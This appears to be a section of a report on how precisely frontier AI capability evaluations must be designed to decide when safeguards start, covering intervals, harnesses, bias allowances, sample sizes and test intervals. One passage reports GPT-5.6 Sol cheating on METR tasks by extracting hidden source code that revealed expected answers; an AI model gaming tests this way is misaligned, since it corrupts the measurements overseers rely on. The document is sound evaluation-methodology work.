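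A judge's instructions also affect its grading, but not predictably. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a structured scoring guide with a one-sentence instruction reduced one judge's agreement with the reference labels by 4.8 to 6.5 points. For a second pairing of judge and model, the effect differed in size and, on hard questions, also in direction. Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect on their own tasks rather than apply a standard correction.

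### Small samples in safeguard evaluations

The evaluations that matter most for safeguards are often the smallest, because realistic tasks are expensive. The usual confidence interval, based on the normal distribution, is too narrow for small evaluations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations of different sizes for models with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions.

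The usual interval fails when a model solves none of the tasks, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval has no width. A developer could mistake this for certainty when deciding that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an adjusted formula that still works near 0% and 100%, or a simple Bayesian method. For a model that fails all 20 tasks in a suite, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16%.

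The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In its published results, one model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 6 of 10. Those counts give 95% Wilson intervals of 11–60% and 31–83% for the models' true success rates. If two models with the same true success rate made 10 attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, their successes would be split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 in 37% of cases.

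These intervals cover only the variation between attempts. If all 10 attempts are on the same range, n is 1 in the variance formula and K is 10. A hundred more attempts would show precisely how often the model breaks into that network, but would reveal very little about how it would do against a different one.

Trials with human participants have the same problem. In a randomised trial of 153 people, researchers tested whether mid-2025 AI models helped novices with biology laboratory work. They estimated that novices with AI succeeded 1.4 times as often as those without it, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a reduction in success of about a quarter and more than a doubling.

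If a developer's threshold were a doubling of success, the trial would leave about a 13% chance that the true effect exceeds it. This assumes that the uncertainty is normal on a logarithmic scale and that every effect was equally plausible beforehand. A developer who considered a missed crossing 20 times as bad as a false alarm could not rule out a crossing. Even showing that AI helped at all would have taken about 540 participants, if the estimate had stayed at 1.4. These figures don't account for AI progress since the trial, which could make its result too low for current models.

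External evaluators also have little time. In September, METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. One was a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another involved judging conceptual arguments. Each task can produce a precise result, but five tasks are a small sample of the work involved in AI research. If they were scored only as pass or fail, σ could be as high as 22 points. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it wasn't meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

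### Time horizons near the limit of the test

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. A four-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone.

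The fit becomes less reliable when a model solves most of the suite, because few tasks are hard enough to show where it starts to fail. In a January 2026 post for METR, one of the method's main authors wrote that the intervals had historically extended about a factor of two in each direction and were getting wider. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

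METR (2026) responded by enlarging the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models.

The larger suite soon became too easy for the models as well. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the 95% interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original trend. At that rate, the interval for Mythos Preview covers nearly 11 months of progress, and thresholds of 10 and 50 hours would both fall inside it.

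On 20 November 2026, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the new tests, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

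Longer tasks address the shortage of hard tasks. Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but they bring back grader error because no automatic check can decide whether an evaluation design is useful. An evaluator could estimate that error by having several researchers score the same designs independently.

### Scoring rules and harnesses can matter more

None of the intervals so far includes the effect of changing the rules. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

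| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, or more than 18 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The 95% interval for the standard method contains neither of the other two estimates. Someone who saw only that interval would think 71 hours was very unlikely, but whether evaluators get that estimate depends on a choice they could reasonably make differently.

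Each way of scoring attempts in which a model cheats can introduce bias. Counting them as failures makes the score too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes makes it too high if the model couldn't. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. For a threshold on hacking ability, breaking the test might itself be evidence of the dangerous skill.

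METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work on a task, can have a similarly large effect. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently AI systems learn to solve unfamiliar abstract puzzles. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral Standard harness and 99.9% with a specialised one called Provider Adapter. The gap is 37 points, whereas σ for 100 independent pass-or-fail tasks is at most 5 points.

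The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the relevant score for a safeguard threshold is the one a capable attacker could get from the model. The higher figure would be the better choice if attackers could build or obtain a harness comparable to the one that produced it. If they couldn't, it would overstate what they could do with the model. A threshold based on the Standard harness would still need an allowance for better harnesses.

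Differences between harnesses are usually smaller than that. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 computing tasks, using results for 17 models with six harnesses. Beyond each harness's average effect, a given model's score varied between harnesses with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's own intervals reflected only variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

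OpenAI has acknowledged a similar limitation in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Messing quotes its warning that resampling the attempts on each problem "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". He recommends treating any interval based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

Developers who can choose any harness can also choose which result to report. Messing describes how Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best score. With a safeguard threshold, developers instead benefit from a low score, because it lets them avoid safeguards. If scores varied randomly across harnesses with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, a developer who tried six harnesses and reported the lowest score would understate the average by about 4.4 points.

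Faulty tasks also shift scores in a consistent direction. If a broken checker rejects every correct answer to 4% of the tasks, a model with a true score of 52 will average 49.9, just below a threshold of 50. The same developer of METR's method warns that broken tasks could keep every model from scoring above 98%, which would make the measured horizon for 99% success zero for all of them. Such faults can also make prompts look more important than they are. One of the prompts Messing tried on MMLU didn't tell models to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off as a result. Marking those as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from under 3% to 70%.

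Statistical models can help find faulty tasks. NIST estimates the difficulty of each question from the results of many language models, and suggests that unusual estimates can indicate problems. A task that weak models solve and strong models fail is worth checking by hand. This method is less useful for the hardest tasks, because every model fails both broken tasks and very difficult ones.

### Which error to reduce first

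A precision target for an AI capability score should first account for bias from harnesses, scoring rules and faulty tasks. This bias counts directly toward the total allowable error, and it often takes little work to investigate. Rescoring existing runs under a different rule for cheating requires no new runs, and trying a second harness requires only one more set of runs on the same tasks. If either change could move the score across the threshold, adding more tasks should wait.

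Task sampling should come next, though on a suite the size of Terminal-Bench 2.0 it can still be the larger random error. With 89 pass-or-fail tasks and a score near 50%, σ from the tasks is 5.3 points, compared with 3.5 from the harness. The two are equal at about 200 tasks. The combined σ is 6.4 points with 89 tasks and 4.3 with 400, and it would stay above 3.5 however many tasks the developer added. Beyond a few hundred tasks, testing several harnesses would improve precision more than adding tasks.

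If an AI judge marks the answers, the developer should add a second and third judge before expanding the test suite, and compare all three with human experts on a sample of answers. Once there are enough repeated runs to show how inconsistent the model is, the developer should usually leave further runs until last.

A precision limit based on the intervals published for today's evaluations would leave out most of the errors that have moved scores furthest. A developer could meet it by rerunning the same tasks with the same harness and judge. Laboratories take a similar approach when they base a limit on the state of the art.

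## A worked precision specification for a capability evaluation

Suppose a developer tests how well its models can break into computer networks, and its policy requires safeguards once a model's score reaches 50%. The test, the policy, and all input numbers in this section without a named source are invented. The results are calculated from the inputs, assuming normally distributed error.

Before testing, the developer decides to accept a 5% chance of missing a model whose true score is 60, which is 10 points above the threshold, and to reserve 4 of those 10 points for downward bias that its testers may have failed to find.

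### Reasons for the inputs

The specification takes the threshold as given, but the threshold needs its own justification. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes working backwards from expected harm, using an explicit model of an AI system's release conditions and how people could misuse it. The paper suggests a minimum threshold for hacking but acknowledges that important quantitative uncertainties remain. For biological weapons, it still lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage. These uncertainties would make a threshold of exactly 50% less certain than it looks.

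The developer also needs a reason for accepting a 5% chance of a miss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI with the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead of such risk limits. If a developer applied the upper nuclear limit to a model above the threshold, a 5% chance of a miss would be tolerable only if the missed model had at most a 1 in 500 chance of causing a death in a year. A developer who thought harm more likely than that would need to set the chance of a miss below 5%.

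The bias allowance depends on how hard others might try to bring out the model's abilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that others may put much more effort into this than the company does when it assesses risk, so its evaluations should be conservative. The company makes an exception for automated AI research, where it doesn't expect others to try much harder than it does. By that reasoning, a test of hacking ability needs a larger allowance than a test of AI research.

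### From the decision to a number of tasks

The 4 points for bias leave 6 for random error, so σ can be at most 6/1.645, or about 3.65 points. If the tasks are independent and the model attempts each one once, the developer needs

n = 0.25/0.0365² ≈ 188 tasks

where 0.25 is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result at a score of 50%.

Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed. Suppose that differences between tasks contribute 0.15 to the variance and the model's inconsistency on each task contributes 0.10. With five runs per task, the variance per task falls from 0.25 to 0.15 + 0.10/5, or 0.17, and the developer needs 128 tasks instead of 188. But the developer also has to pay for 640 runs instead of 188. Trading 60 tasks for 452 extra runs is worthwhile only if writing a task costs more than about 7.5 times as much as running it once. Even with unlimited runs,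 the developer would need 113 tasks.

The developer won't know how the variance divides between and within tasks until it has run some. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends estimating the sample size from a pilot and then adding a margin. If the variance were 0.20 between tasks and 0.05 within them, 128 tasks with five runs each would give a σ of about 4.05 points, and the chance of missing a model at 60 would be 7% instead of 5%. The developer would need 158 tasks to bring it back to 5%. Running every task once avoids the need to know the split, because the total variance is the same however it divides.

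The pilot should also include repeated runs of the whole suite. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which tested the stability of language models' reasoning scores, found 10 model-benchmark pairs whose scores had a standard deviation of at least 4 points between runs. Variation that large would exceed the 3.65-point limit even without any uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

A developer may instead start with an existing suite and calculate the smallest gap it can detect. With 100 tasks, σ is 5 points, so the smallest gap that meets the 5% limit is 4 + 1.645 × 5, or 12.2 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls the equivalent figure for an experiment its minimum detectable effect and treats it as the experiment's resolution. If the developer needs to detect a model at 60, this suite is too small.

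A safeguard threshold concerns one model, so a sample size copied from a study comparing two models could be badly wrong. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes between detecting a difference between two models and setting a bound on one model's rate of harmful behaviour. An evaluation needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model behaves unsafely 1% of the time and the other half as often, if the results are treated as separate samples rather than paired by prompt. Several suites far too small for that comparison are still large enough to set a useful bound on one model.

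### Tightening the requirement

A gap of 10 points suits the first version of the specification, but the developer may want to catch smaller crossings as its models improve. If the last model scored 15 and the next one crosses the threshold of 50, it will probably do so by a wide margin, which a small suite can detect. If the last model scored 46, a crossing by only a few points is quite likely.

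The developer should therefore set the gap before it sees the new score, using earlier models' results and their rate of improvement. The table uses the same 5% miss rate and 4-point bias allowance. Its last column shows how many fewer tasks the developer would need if it improved its elicitation enough to reduce that allowance to 2 points.

| Smallest gap to catch (points) | Left for random error (points) | Tasks needed | Tasks saved if the bias allowance falls to 2 |
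|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 27 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 188 | 82 |
| 6 | 2 | 1,692 | 1,269 |
| 4 | 0 | no number is enough | 1,692 tasks would become enough |

As the gap the developer wants to catch shrinks, writing more tasks is at first cheaper than hiring a second elicitation team. Suppose each task costs $1,000 to write and check, and the team costs $100,000 and justifies cutting the allowance by 2 points. The team would save $6,000 worth of tasks at a gap of 20 points, $82,000 at 10, about $132,000 at 9, and about $1.3 million at 6. The developer should therefore switch from writing more tasks to hiring the team at a gap somewhere between 10 and 9 points.

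Better elicitation will also stop being enough at some point. The allowance can't reach zero while testers remain unsure what a more skilled team could achieve, and the evaluation can't resolve a gap smaller than the allowance. The developer then has to start safeguards earlier. Lowering the trigger score from 50 to 46 effectively widens a 6-point gap to 10 points, so 188 tasks would again be enough. But it also produces more false alarms. If the suspected bias turned out not to exist, a model with a true score of 46 would trigger safeguards half the time.

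The schedule should say in advance when each change takes effect. Otherwise a developer close to a release could keep adding tasks because that looks more rigorous, even if most of the remaining error is bias.

### Five successive models

The medical simulations assigned a true value, added error, and compared the resulting decisions. The same steps work for a series of models. Suppose the developer releases five, with true scores of 30, 38, 46, 54 and 62, and adds safeguards to any that score at least 50. Only the last two need safeguards.

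The next table gives the chance of a wrong decision for each model. The σ is 5 points with 100 tasks and 2.5 points with 400.

| True score | σ = 5, no bias | σ = 2.5, no bias | σ = 5, scores 4 points too low | σ = 2.5, scores 4 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 38 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 46 | 21% | 5.5% | 5.5% | under 0.1% |
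| 54 | 21% | 5.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 62 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | 5.5% | under 0.1% |

If the evaluation has no bias, quadrupling the number of tasks reduces the chance of missing the model at 54 from 21% to 5.5%, and the expected number of wrong decisions across the series from 0.44 to 0.11.

With the bias, the scores of the first model that needs safeguards centre on exactly 50, so half of them fall below the threshold at either σ. The extra 300 tasks prevent most of the misses at 62 and most of the false alarms at 46, but they do not reduce the chance of missing this model, so the expected number of wrong decisions falls only from 0.61 to 0.50.

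Averaging the misclassification rate over the five models would hide which kind of error each evaluation makes. The average is 10% for the biased evaluation with 400 tasks and 9% for the unbiased evaluation with 100. But nearly all of the biased evaluation's expected errors are missed crossings, while half of the unbiased evaluation's are false alarms.

The original specification permits the miss at 54, since it requires the evaluation to catch only models at 60 or above. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how soon the next model arrives. If scores rise by 2 points a month, the models at 54 and 62 are four months apart, and a dangerous model could go without safeguards for that long. The model at 62 would probably trigger them, but it might not if the developer used the same tasks both times, because a selection of tasks that lowered the first score would probably lower the second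 as well.

### Allowing for progress between tests

The specification so far has no buffer for progress between tests. If true scores rise by r points a month and tests are Δt months apart, the developer should go without safeguards only while

score + b + zσ + rΔt < T

Here b is the allowance for downward bias, z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a miss, and rΔt is the expected improvement before the next test. With 188 tasks, b is 4 points and zσ is 6 points. If scores rise by 2 points a month and tests are two months apart, rΔt is 4 points. The three terms add up to 14 points, so safeguards start at a score of 36.

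The new trigger of 36 is 14 points below the original 50, but progress between tests accounts for only 4 of those points. The other 10 arise because the first specification limited the chance of missing a model 10 points above the threshold, whereas this rule limits the chance of missing one at the threshold itself. A model with a true score of 46 today could reach 50 by the next test. If the evaluation scores it 4 points too low, its scores centre on 42, and 5% of them fall below 36.

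If the rule were applied to the five models with the full 4-point bias, it would trigger safeguards about 29% of the time for the model at 38 and about 95% of the time for the model at 46. Safeguards would usually begin one model before the crossing. Without the bias, the model at 38 would trigger them 71% of the time, so the developer's caution would result in several extra months of safeguards.

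Google DeepMind's alert threshold is the real counterpart of this rule. If faster progress makes the safety buffer too small, the company may test more often, which reduces Δt in the formula, or adjust the alert threshold, which lowers the trigger score. It may also update the threshold after a model reaches it, if the model still seems far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. The framework gives no figure for the buffer.

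*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised an earlier version for the same omission and gave it 10% for evaluation frequency. The review also objected to retesting only after someone notices a jump in capability, because by then the jump may be larger than the safeguards can handle. Setting a fixed maximum interval between evaluations would address that objection, and the interval is needed anyway to calculate rΔt for the rule.

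A growth rate of 2 points a month is realistic for some tests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI models completed 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and 50% about two years later, a gain of about 1.7 points a month. The Institute also reports that success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40% in the same period, or roughly 1.5 points a month.

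A two-year average can understate how fast scores rise near a threshold. Scores often rise slowly at first, faster in the middle of the range and slowly again near 100%. If the hacking scores followed a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, they rose by about 0.8 points a month when they were at 9% and 2.4 points a month at 50%. A developer that measured growth while its models were weak would set the buffer too small.

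Some abilities have improved much faster. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that success on its test rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6 within a year, which is at least 6 points a month. With the invented threshold of 50 and growth of 6.25 points a month, safeguards would have had to start at a score of 27.5 if tests ran every two months. If tests ran every six months, safeguards would have had to start at 2.5, so even Claude Opus 4 would have needed them.

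The growth rate can change. The institute's post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two later models substantially exceeded both trends. Task length isn't a percentage score, so these figures don't give a value for r, but they suggest that a developer should re-estimate r at every test and use the fastest rate it considers plausible.

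Testing more often and testing more precisely can both raise the trigger score. In the invented case, running the 188 tasks every month instead of every two months raises it from 36 to 38. Doubling the suite to 376 tasks and keeping the two-month interval raises it to 37.8. Both options double the number of runs, but monthly testing requires no new tasks. If the score rises by 6 points a month, the trigger is 34 with monthly testing and 29.8 with the larger suite.

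### Tests at different levels of danger

The invented evaluation uses one suite and one score. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, instead model many tests arranged along a scale of danger. Their estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test detects. The tests can miss an ability but cannot give false positives, so the estimate is never too high.

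How well the tests cover each level is a detection rate, λ. If λ is the same at every level, the estimate falls short of the model's true level by about 1/λ on average. The chance that testers still haven't detected a crossing when the model is x levels above the threshold is

chance of a missed crossing = e^(−λx)

Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and models whose danger rises by one level per time step. Their results imply detection rates of 2 for a well-tested scenario and 0.5 for a poorly tested one. Good testing detects that a model has crossed the threshold after half a step on average, while poor testing takes about 1.5 steps when it succeeds and has just under a 0.1 chance of never detecting the crossing.

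They then reduce the detection rate to 0.1 above level 6, as if testers had run out of resources for harder tests. Testers then have only one level beyond the threshold to catch the model before their tests become almost useless. The chance of never detecting the crossing rises from almost zero to around 0.1 with good testing below level 6, and from just under 0.1 to 0.4 with poor testing there. Focusing testing above level 6 instead delays detection by about one step and leaves testers with a poor idea of the danger until the model is past the threshold.

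Bova and colleagues find that a developer who spends a limited budget only on tests just ahead of current models will underestimate the danger by a growing amount. If the developer instead tests only around a distant threshold, it won't see the trend towards that threshold and may be unprepared when a model crosses it. They therefore recommend dividing the budget at each step between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers.

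The test-interval rule has the same two requirements. Weak models would score near zero on a suite of very hard tasks, so the developer couldn't estimate r until its models were close to the threshold. With only easy tasks, the developer could measure growth early but would learn little about whether a model had crossed the threshold. The 188 tasks should therefore include some that current models can solve and some much harder than the threshold requires. The formula from Bova and colleagues implies a guard band, though they don't calculate one. To limit the chance of a miss at the threshold to 5%, testers would have to act 3/λ levels early, which is 1.5 levels with good testing and 6 with poor testing. Acting 6 levels early would put the trigger below the bottom of the scale, so a developer with poor tests would need safeguards on every model.

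Bova and colleagues also warn against delay, because a developer who starts late must invest more in less time and knows less about how fast the danger is growing. In the invented case, a developer whose model scores 26 has five months before scores reach the trigger of 36. If its suite has 27 tasks, it must write 161 more in that time.

Their model is an illustration, with detection rates chosen for clarity, so the direction of their findings is more useful than the numbers. They looked at real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and found that the published results were not enough to work out λ. Real tests also produce false positives, and danger may not fit on a single scale.

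### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time. The middle column uses a trigger at the threshold, as in the first version of the specification. The last column uses the test-interval rule with 188 tasks.

| Assumption changed | Tasks needed to catch a model 10 points above T | Score at which safeguards start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 188 | 36 |
| Bias allowance of 2 points instead of 4 | 106 | 38 |
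| Bias allowance of 8 points instead of 4 | 1,692 | 32 |
| Miss rate of 1% instead of 5% | 376 | 33.5 |
| σ three times as large because tasks are closely related | about 1,700 | 24 |
| Growth of 6 points a month instead of 2 | 188 | 28 |
| Six months between tests instead of two | 188 | 28 |
| Threshold of 45 instead of 50 | 188 | 31 |

The allowance for bias has the strongest effect on the number of tasks needed. Doubling it multiplies that number by nine, and an allowance of 10 points would make the requirement impossible to meet. Closely related tasks can increase the number almost as much, but a pilot can reveal this problem, and the developer can fix it by writing more varied tasks. The developer has no equally direct way to find out how much bias remains.

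Closely related tasks move the trigger score furthest, by 12 points. Once the developer has dealt with those, progress between tests has the largest effect on when safeguards start, because the monthly growth rate, r, is so uncertain. Reported rates for real tests range from about 1.5 to more than 6 points a month. With tests two months apart, that range moves the trigger score by more than 9 points, compared with 2.5 points for tightening the miss rate from 5% to 1%. The developer can't choose r, but testing monthly would halve the effect of an error in it.

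An error in the threshold T moves the trigger by the same number of points, and adding tasks to the evaluation doesn't reduce that error. If experts disagree about whether T should be 45 or 50, the developer could use 45.

### What to write down

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) shows what can happen when a specification leaves details open. It tested whether AI models know the Australian rules that clinicians must follow on matters such as prescribing, billing and vaccination. A high score is good news here, unlike in a test of hacking ability, but the decision has the same form. Before running any model, Epstein set a threshold of 90% and a rule with three outcomes, based on the leading model's 95% confidence interval. Models failed if the whole interval was below the threshold and passed if it was all above. If the interval included the threshold, the benchmark needed more questions.

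After seeing early results, Epstein raised the threshold from 90% to 95% and disclosed the change. It did so on clinical grounds, because an error rate of one in ten seemed too high for rules that decide who gets a subsidy or a vaccine. The leading model later scored 92.7% on 137 questions, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the result is undecided under either threshold. If the model's score stayed the same, it would take about 350 questions to show that it clearly fails at 95%.

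Before Epstein corrected one outdated answer, the figure was about 205, and one more mistake in the answer key would have changed the result from undecided to a failure. The rule has no maximum number of questions, and Epstein notes that repeatedly checking the result while adding questions would raise the error rate. The leading model's score is also the highest of 28 noisy estimates, so it is more likely than the others to be too high by luck.

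A developer deciding on safeguards would have a commercial reason to settle such details in its own favour. It should therefore record them before testing. Gekker and colleagues add that a capability threshold needs a justification for why reaching it makes the threat more likely. For the invented evaluation, the written specification would state:

| Item | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to add safeguards before release, and who decides |
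| Threshold and its justification | 50%, with the reason why this level makes serious attacks more likely |
| What the score represents | Success on a wider set of similar hacking tasks, with the tools a capable attacker could obtain |
| Smallest gap and accepted miss rate | 10 points above the threshold, missed at most 5% of the time |
| Bias allowance and the evidence for it | 4 points, from a comparison with a second elicitation team |
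| Largest σ and what it includes | 3.65 points, covering tasks, runs, graders and harnesses |
| Sample size | 188 tasks run once, or 128 run five times if a pilot supports it; more if graders or harnesses add error |
| Rule for extending the test | No extra tasks after the first result, unless the limits allow for repeated checks and a maximum is set |
| Growth rate and longest test interval | 2 points a month, re-estimated at every test; two months |
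| Trigger score | 36, recalculated whenever an input changes |
| Scoring rules | How to count cheating, failed runs, and tasks or answers found to be faulty |
| Tightening schedule | When to add tasks, when to pay for better elicitation, and when to lower the trigger |
| Action if the test can't meet the specification | Add safeguards |
| Changes | Made before results are known, with the date, the reason and the person who approved them |
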